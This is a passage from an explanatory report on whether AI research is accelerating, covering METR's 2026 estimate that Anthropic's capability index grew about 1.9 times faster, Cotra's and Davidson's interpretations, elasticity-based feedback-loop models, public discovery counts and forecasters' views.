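A better approach is to measure how quickly the company's models improve. METR did this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

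The data METR saw included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic never released, as well as measurements from the main training of models and from the reinforcement learning that follows it. Anthropic also shared its analyses of how much AI was speeding up research and its forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

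METR learned the date when most of Anthropic's employees could start using each model. These dates are more useful than release dates for studying a feedback loop, because a model can help with research as soon as staff have it, even if it is never released to the public.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

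The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the parts of the assessment that matter most for an intelligence explosion. A benchmark trend can show that models are improving faster, but explaining why requires the data on algorithms and bottlenecks. Even those data might not be enough, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

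METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate

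METR's main public measurement compares how fast the AECI grew after October 2025 with how fast it grew between March 2024 and October 2025. The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many AI benchmarks. The score grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
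|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | from near 1.3 to near 3 times |

The confidence interval understates the total uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also has to assume how the difficulty of the benchmarks' tasks is distributed in order to combine the benchmarks into one scale. Other assumptions give values from as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to as high as 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

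METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models. The main analysis may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the estimate of 1.4 too low. Which explanation is right matters because progress at 1.4 times the old rate needs much less help from AI than progress at twice that rate.

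The overall judgement that the pace roughly doubled also rests on the redacted evidence, and most but not all of METR's team shared it. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work. On many of Anthropic's benchmarks, the best models already get nearly everything right. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

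Even if the estimate of 1.9 is exactly right, it compares just two periods, so it can't distinguish a one-time speed-up from self-sustaining acceleration.

### A jump with Mythos and a smaller change of slope

Much of the improvement came with Mythos, a family of models above Anthropic's Opus models, so the estimated speedup depends heavily on which model the faster trend starts with. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that if the trend starts with Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The later start gives a much steeper line because the score rose by about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

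A reader discussing *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an analysis in which Anthropic fitted a line to its leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. But Opus 4.7 was only one point above the line, within the range of error, so having Mythos did not immediately lift Anthropic's other models above their old trend.

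The pattern suggests a jump to a better class of model, perhaps with no change in the underlying rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this reading of the public models alone, but argues that the internal models rule it out because they kept improving quickly after Mythos Preview. Including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

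This objection does not rule out a mixed account, in which a jump is followed by faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this fitted the scores quite well. The line is 1.69 times as steep if it begins ten weeks after staff first got Mythos, to allow time for its help to affect new models.

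More data of the same kind would distinguish the two accounts only slowly. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year. If the slope became 1.9 times as steep, the score would rise by 28.5 points in the first year and 57 over two years. If the score instead jumped six points immediately and the slope became 1.63 times as steep, it would rise by about 30.5 points in the first year and 55 over two years. Real scores are too noisy for a two-point gap to be strong evidence for either account.

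The mixed account does not yet explain what caused the jump. A larger model normally takes more computing power to train, yet METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. To reconcile the two, dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have used about as much computing power as the long-run trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less.

dprkay's own hypothesis is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the rate. This would be stronger evidence for an accelerating loop than a single step to 1.9, since the pace would have risen again after the first increase. But dprkay also warns that it could be noise that happens to match what people expected to see.

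### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate is subjective and has substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's researchers had not agreed on a figure of their own.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the same share gives a factor of about 1.2.

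Hiring is another possible cause, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. The pace of progress has also doubled before without much help from AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the leading ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's trend showed no such change until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled.

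OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold once, a year apart. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later speed-up shouldn't have the same cause, which is a good objection to inferring AI's contribution from the trend alone. The objection is consistent with METR's view of what started the acceleration in late 2025, but not with its view of what was sustaining the pace a year later. OpenAI's progress continued at its new rate after 2024, so a faster pace can evidently last without a large contribution from AI. METR's reasons for thinking Anthropic's case is different are in the redacted material.

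METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life", meaning early indications that AI might soon do so. The acceleration up to October therefore came mostly from AI helping people.

How much AI contributes matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI automating research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

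In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true value above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

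METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra goes further and reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. Because the estimates are so close to two and so uncertain, it was hard to justify firmly denying that the threshold had been crossed, and it is also hard to justify firmly asserting that it has been.

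### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Her calculation makes four assumptions:

1. AI has roughly doubled the pace of capability progress, while the computing power for training has grown no faster than before.
2. Capability depends on that computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so faster software progress has to account for the whole increase.
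3. Software progress depends equally on research labour and computing power for experiments, in a Cobb–Douglas formula, and only labour has sped up.
4. Ideas get harder to find as software improves, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate.

The first two assumptions determine how fast software must improve. Redwood Research estimates that software normally provides two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third. If total progress doubles while training runs contribute the same amount as before, software must contribute five-thirds of the old total, or 2.5 times its previous contribution. If software and training runs normally contribute equally, software must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

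Under the third assumption, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Researchers must work four times as fast to double the pace of software progress, and nine times as fast to triple it. So the uplift required at the start of the acceleration is between four and nine times.

The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 to Cotra's 0.5, and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies these exponents to METR's central judgement and the two values on either side of it. It assumes that software provides two-thirds of normal progress.

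| Overall pace | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 times | 7.2 | 12 | 16 | 102 |

An uplift of two would be an ordinary improvement in tools, while an uplift of 16 would mean the laboratory was working in a very unusual way. METR's estimate of the pace is uncertain enough to allow either, even if the exponent is exactly 0.5. When Anthropic published its fourfold survey figure for Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40. Redwood Research thought that estimate was far too high.

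The fourth assumption raises the requirement further, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster when software improves faster. The usual growth in staff and computing power offsets only the usual growth in difficulty, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

Jones's equation gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose efficiency would normally triple in a year but now grows 2.5 times as fast. After three months, it is about 1.5 times as high as on the old trend. With λ at 1 and β at 0.7, the next proportional gain is then a third harder than it would have been. Because the pace of progress rises only with the square root of labour, keeping up the faster pace requires an uplift nearly 1.8 times as large, about 11 instead of 6. After six months, the uplift must be about 20.

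Cotra herself estimates that the uplift is perhaps ten after several months of faster progress due to AI, though she stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. An uplift of ten is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team loses time to coordination. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

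She notes that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported in October. This agreement adds little, because METR regards the polls as very loose evidence, and employees may have been judging how fast they finish tasks, not how much useful research they get done. Ten is also hard to reconcile with Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview, since labour uplift would have had to grow more than sixfold between April and October for both to be right. Either AI became a far better research assistant in those six months, or the earlier guess was too low, or part of the doubling has another cause.

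Cotra then argues that the acceleration could compound, since more capable AI should increase the uplift again. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But under her fourth assumption, the uplift must keep rising just to maintain the doubled pace, so progress speeds up again only if the uplift rises faster than maintaining that pace requires.

### Davidson's three stages

Six days after Cotra's essay, Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's simulations of full automation, published a more cautious interpretation, *Updates from METR report* (2026). It separates two conclusions people might draw from METR's assessment. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The other is that progress will keep accelerating after it does.

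Davidson considers the evidence for earlier automation strong. AI is already much better at research than he had realised, and it is improving faster, so Anthropic is closer to full automation and is approaching it more quickly. Whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation depends on how strong the feedback loop is when computing power is held fixed. Davidson divides that loop into three stages.

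**From capability to labour.** The first stage is the increase in quality-adjusted research labour that comes from more capable AI. Davidson has changed his mind most about this stage, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have brought a large rise in labour.

However, this evidence comes from a period of partial automation, so some of the gain may not repeat. When AI takes over a task that used to hold everyone up, it frees people for the rest of their work. Once AI does every task, that source of gains is gone, and further labour has to come from more, faster or better AI researchers. Companies have also been spending much more on running AI. According to dprkay, spending among OpenAI's heaviest users in research seems to have doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 a day. If Anthropic's spending rose similarly, part of its extra labour came from buying more AI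 work, which a company with a fixed supply of chips could not keep doing.

More labour may add little to total research effort if researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments. On the strongest version of this view, faster labour should hardly have helped Anthropic, because its computing power had not started to grow faster. Davidson thinks the doubled pace of progress rules that version out, provided that AI labour caused the doubling.

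The doubled pace doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.8. A tenfold labour uplift then makes research effort 2.7 times as large, compared with 3.2 times in the Cobb–Douglas case. Nobody could detect that difference in METR's public data. But a thousandfold uplift makes research effort only about 8 times as large, rather than about 32.

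Davidson also points out that Anthropic's experience does not test how much algorithmic progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. METR found no clear bottleneck ahead, which he counts as evidence on the other side, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson therefore changes his view of this stage only slightly.

**From research effort to capability.** The last stage concerns how much further AI improves when total research effort rises. Davidson thinks some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, as it did when reinforcement learning started to work well. That makes him slightly more optimistic about the returns to research.

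He adds that people who doubt AI's contribution should revise their view of this stage more. If AI labour did not cause the faster progress, ordinary research effort must have produced more than expected. This follows only if the acceleration is real. Even if it is, the higher returns may not last, because a new training method may bring several quick gains and then run out of easy ones.

The strength of the loop is the product of its three stages. Suppose AI that is 1% more capable supplies 2% more labour, 1% more labour raises total research effort by 0.5%, and 1% more effort eventually makes AI 1.2% more capable. The strength is then 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, above the threshold of 1. If a chip shortage cuts the 0.5 to 0.3, the strength falls to 0.72 and progress slows despite the large gain in labour.

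Davidson concludes that the assessment is definitely evidence for accelerating progress, but that it "still could go either way". This is easier to defend than Cotra's extrapolation. METR's evidence is strongest on how much labour AI now adds, and weakest on what happens when that labour grows much further with no new chips, which is when an intelligence explosion would have to sustain itself.

Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks society can't handle that even if the pace never rises again. At three times the pace, AI would advance as much in the two years it might take to pass a law as it used to in six.

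## What evidence would tell a slow loop from a fast one

Anthropic's doubled pace is the clearest speed-up in any of the feedback loops described so far, but AI did a larger share of the work in several others. The table compares seven of these loops.

| Loop | What fed back | Work that machines did | What stayed fixed | Growth that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Faster computers for design | Simulation and layout | Nothing; research effort rose 18-fold | Density doubled every two years |
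| EURISKO | New rules of thumb | The search, with Lenat pruning the results | The hardware and most of the notation | Early gains, then a stall |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Better scaffolds | All the edits | The language model | Score rose from 20% to 50%, about a third of it through feedback |
| AIDE² | Its own improved code | All the edits | The language model | Seven improvements in eight days, with no clear trend |
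| AI software research before coding agents | Very little | Almost none | Nothing; staff and chips both grew | Roughly exponential |
| Google, to October 2026 | AI-written code and faster training | Most of the code, with people steering | Nothing | Steady, with one model above trend |
| Anthropic, to October 2026 | AI-written code and research help | Most of the code, but not the most important training work | Nothing | About twice the earlier pace |

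In the loops where AI did nearly all the work, it improved only part of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² rewrote their scaffolds around an unchanged model, so their results are weak evidence about a loop that also builds new models. In the loops that produced better models, people did much of the research and companies kept adding staff and chips. Good's argument concerns a loop that improves whole AI systems without human researchers, and a self-sustaining acceleration would also have to continue on a fixed supply of chips. None of the seven cases comes close to meeting all these conditions.

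### What each kind of loop predicts

Since no one has watched such a loop run, the best test available is to work out how the possible outcomes would differ.

| | Fading loop | Steady exponential | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of efficiency, with staff and chips fixed | Each takes longer than the last | All take the same time | Each takes less time than the last |
| Work needed for the next doubling, compared with the work AI can do | Grows faster | Grows equally fast | Grows more slowly |
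| Effect of a tool that doubles research output, with staff and chips fixed | Growth rate jumps, then falls | Growth rate jumps and stays there | Growth rate jumps and keeps rising |
| AI does all the research and chips keep growing exponentially | Growth settles at a constant rate | Growth rate keeps rising | Growth rate rises faster still |

The evidence is easiest to misread when inputs are growing. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so that r is 0.75 and the loop fades if left to itself. While people do all the research and their number triples each year, efficiency grows about 2.3-fold a year. AI then takes over all the research, with no initial jump, at a company whose number of chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Efficiency growth climbs toward 36-fold a year, which is more than four times the old rate on a logarithmic scale, and gets most of the way there in about five years. The company's staff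 would see years of acceleration, but if the company stopped buying chips, the growth rate would start to fall.

Freezing hiring and chip purchases would reveal a loop like this one, but no company is likely to try that while its rivals keep buying. The practical alternative is to record every input and work out how much of the growth each one accounts for.

### Why two periods are not enough

METR's figure of 1.9 compares only two periods, so the pace could later hold steady, rise or fall. If the AECI rose by 15 points a year and then by 28.5, another year at 28.5 points would suggest a one-time speed-up. A rise of 54 points would mean that the pace had nearly doubled again, and a rise of only 20 would suggest that the faster year was a temporary burst.

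A third period helps only if the measurement is precise enough. METR's estimate is so uncertain that a similar comparison could easily miss a further 1.2-fold rise in pace. Yet a pace that rose 1.2-fold every year would be about 2.5 times as high after five years.

Fitting a curve to many models uses more of the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several candidate curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability, then compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three measures show strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

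The acceleration seems to come from reasoning models, though, and a new kind of model can change the slope once. A curve that bends upwards will then usually fit better than a single straight line, even if the slope has been constant since the change. It would be fairer to compare the hyperbola with two straight lines joined at the change. The three measures probably also share some weaknesses, since they all rely on tasks with answers that are easy to grade, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measures would be.

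A jump by a single model is even harder to interpret. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, but on or slightly below the trend for tasks completed 80% of the time. From Anthropic's own scores, Todd estimated that Mythos would complete tasks about six hours long 80% of the time, which would be six months of progress in two months.

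Only results from later models can show why a model jumped above the earlier trend. If the jump was luck, later models should fall back to the trend. If it came from a single large increase in computing power, they should stay above the trend but improve no faster than before. If it came from AI helping with research, and that help keeps growing, the gap should widen, although hiring could also widen it.

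### Multiplying along each loop and adding the loops

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the feedback directly instead of inferring it from a capability curve. They draw AI research as a diagram whose arrows connect each quantity to the ones it affects. Each arrow has an elasticity, and a loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it.

Their basic model has two loops. One is direct: the current level of efficiency affects how hard the next improvement is. The other is the loop that people usually mean by recursive self-improvement, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Adding the two gives the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration:

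direct loop + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → speed of research) > 1

In Jones's equation, the direct loop has strength 1 − β. If β is 0.6, that is 0.4, so the other loop, which runs through AI capability, must contribute more than 0.6 for growth to accelerate. Suppose 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The second loop then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the total is 0.8, and growth slows. If the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and growth accelerates, even though each individual effect is still below 1.

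To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into one product:

returns to research × (capability → research effort) × (efficiency → capability) > 1

The first factor is r. Davidson's three stages divide the same loop at different points. Loops that pass through the economy, where better AI earns money to buy chips, would add terms, but the calibration leaves them out because they are slower.

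### The calibration, step by step

The calculation has four steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when the computing power used for training grows by a factor of 2.7, which is about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power.
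3. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point.

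On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength required to reach the threshold, well above Naam's estimate of a tenth to a fifth. To reach it, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than four times.

The 15% figure has some basis, because research effort doubles if it grows by 15% per point, compounded continuously, over the 4.5 points that come with one doubling of efficiency. When r is 1, AI has to supply that doubling of research effort each time efficiency doubles, as it does when twice as many AI researchers fit on the same chips.

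### How far the 9% and the 15% can move

The 9% is probably too high as an average. The calculation uses the engineers' reports without adjustment, which Cunningham and colleagues think very likely overstates the gain, and it counts only labour as research effort. If labour and computing power have equal weight, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, and the figure falls to about 4%. The calculation also combines two models, since the engineers were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

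But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first ten points multiplied productivity by only 1.5 and the last six brought the rest of the gain. Productivity would then have grown by about 4% a point at first and 16% a point at the end, which is just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

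The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast efficiency has grown, and Cunningham and colleagues cite very different estimates of that. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, and only the growth rate of efficiency varies.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training at small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
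| 2.5-fold (training at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods, a newer estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a return of 9% is enough for acceleration. So the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on a number that researchers still disagree about by more than a factor of three. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year now that companies spend so much on running AI for research. That would lower r and raise the threshold again.

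Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the middle factor without asking people how productive they feel. An older study of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having about 15% to 30% more computing power for running AI researchers. If companies spend efficiently, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI.

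No company publishes the share of its research budget that goes to running AI. If that share is a tenth, one point adds only 1.5% to 3%. To reach 15%, the share would have to be half on the higher estimate and the whole budget on the lower one. By this route, the loop was far below the threshold when people and experiments took most of the money, but it gets stronger as spending shifts from them to running AI.

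The calibration also predates the best evidence about Anthropic. The paper is from 15 September, seven weeks before METR's assessment, and the paper's main points appeared as early as July in METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates. Later figures allow a rough update. At METR's estimated pace, Anthropic's models gained about 14 points between April and October. Over the same period, the gain that staff reported rose from four times to 12 times, an increase of about 8% per point. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 times for April and Cotra's estimate of ten times for the autumn imply about 13% per point.

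Both results are below 15%, and both cover only labour, so the effect on total research effort was probably smaller. But the April and October figures come from different surveys or different people, and Anthropic's index may be scaled slightly differently from the public ECI. The update gives no clear sign that the loop has crossed the threshold in the original calibration, and it can't rule out a threshold of 7%.

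### Data that would narrow the range

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for figures that would replace most of these guesses:

- the computing power used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing
- research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, recorded separately over several years
- total research spending, with a price index that allows for cheaper chips and rising pay
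- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers counted separately from engineers
- efficiency gains at several sizes of model
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and what agents, people and mixed teams achieve per dollar on real training problems
- randomised trials of how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model.

The trials would measure the most uncertain factor directly. For a month, a company could give some teams its newest model while others kept the previous one, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing which team had which. If the models were one point apart, hardly any trial could separate a gain of 9% from one of 15%. If they were eight points apart, a return of 9% a point would double productivity, and 15% would more than triple it. Such a trial would still not detect a shortage of chips that appeared only once every team had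 the better model.

### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Ord points out that the same progress in AI capability can be linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings. Better data would not remove this problem. A steady rise of 15 ECI points a year is linear, but Cunningham and colleagues, for convenience, define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. On that scale, the same models improve more than three-millionfold a year. Neither description is more correct, so the shape of a capability curve can't by itself show whether AI is improving at an accelerating rate.

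The product of elasticities avoids this difficulty. On a scale where capability rose half as fast in percentage terms, the effect of efficiency on capability would fall from 6.5 to 3.25, but the effect of capability on research effort would double, so the product would stay the same. This is a good reason to prefer estimates of the loop's strength to arguments about which chart bends upwards.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. A system that gets through 99% of hours without a mistake fails about once every 100 hours, and at 99.9% it fails about once every 1,000. Going from 99.9% to 100% makes the average time infinite, although reliability rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

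Ord compares METR's time horizon to this measure. An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI never failed at the kinds of task METR tests. That AI might still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

### Three months of rising growth

Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. It is now 1.72 times its starting value, and its monthly growth rate has tripled. The table shows values it could reach by the end of the year.

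| What happens after month three | Total growth after 12 months |
|---|---|
| Growth returns to 10% a month | 4-fold |
| Growth stays at 30% a month | 18-fold |
| Growth keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month | 310-fold |

The first three months are the same in every row, and a curve through those months could also reach infinity before the year ends. Ord argues that returns measured over a finite period cannot establish what follows unless we already know what kind of equation the process obeys. Faster growth later can make up for slow growth in one period, and a loop can pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it.

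A measured strength above 1 is still evidence for acceleration, and one below 1 is evidence against it. Ord suggests also tracking how the strength changes from one measurement to the next, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. In the example, it would help to know why growth reached 30%. If each month's gain came from a shorter training run, the rise will stop when runs can't get any shorter. If it came from agents taking over more kinds of research, the rise could continue until they had taken over all of them.

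### A loop that improves only some abilities

The loop could also accelerate without AI improving as quickly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which AI uses to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop. An AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper while its ability to run a business or treat a patient improved slowly.

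Efficiency gains must keep improving broad capability for it to accelerate too. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, enough for efficiency to accelerate. If each 1% gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.3%, the total for broad capability is only 0.9, and its growth slows. This could happen if broad abilities depended on data that more efficient training didn't supply.

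A system built to raise benchmark scores might instead discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it, which would help almost everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics.

Most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, which limits what we can learn from them. METR found that maintainers of open-source projects would reject roughly half of recent AI solutions that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A loop could therefore look stronger on benchmarks than it is in a laboratory, and the evidence may be thinnest for the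 research that matters most.

### Discoveries the public can count

Another approach is to count what AI helps people discover. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects public records from three fields and checks whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. The count for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from nine in 2025 to 36 by late June. Microsoft disclosed flaws at about two and a half times the previous year's rate, although only 1.3% of its 2026 entries mention AI.

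In the first half of 2026, the number of all reported flaws grew by 45%, while the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10%. This gap may narrow, because attackers often take months to exploit a flaw. The gap may also mean that many of the extra discoveries matter less.

Mathematics had probably accelerated too. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main online archive of papers roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve problems on two well-known lists. METR called this evidence hard to judge because a count of papers doesn't measure their importance.

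The third field, making algorithms more efficient, is the closest to the feedback loop in AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration in the seven long-running records it examined. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and only one of its updates credited a language model, for a speed-up of 0.6%. In a contest to train an image recogniser as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record by about 23%, which was not unusually large for that contest. AI had made five contributions to the NanoGPT contest, which accounted for a fairly small part of its total progress.

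METR found this puzzling, given how many laboratories have announced efficiency gains from their own AI tools. One explanation is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws. Another is that people who find a flaw usually have a reason to report it, while an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models has a reason to keep it secret. The public record is therefore decent evidence that AI had not transformed open work on algorithms by August, but poor evidence about progress inside Anthropic or Google.

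The number of software flaws an AI discovers can rise dramatically without a feedback loop. Finding a flaw in OpenSSL doesn't make the AI better at finding the next one, and each program contains a limited number of flaws. A more capable model can work through the backlog quickly, after which the number of new discoveries may fall.

### Where the forecasters part

Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from the evidence of 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experts surveyed in August 2025 gave a median 20% chance that AI's effective computing power, which combines chips and efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. In October 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress at one company had already doubled.

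The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts sharply after that estimate. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributing forecasters consider it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, barring a large, deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at nearly every task before 2028. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment similarly, noting that a simple extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also emphasises that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

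Ege Erdil, one of the economists behind the estimates of r for chess and image recognition, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in late November, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even on the view that today's loop is too weak, a 20% chance within about two years is high for an event of this size.

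In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities.

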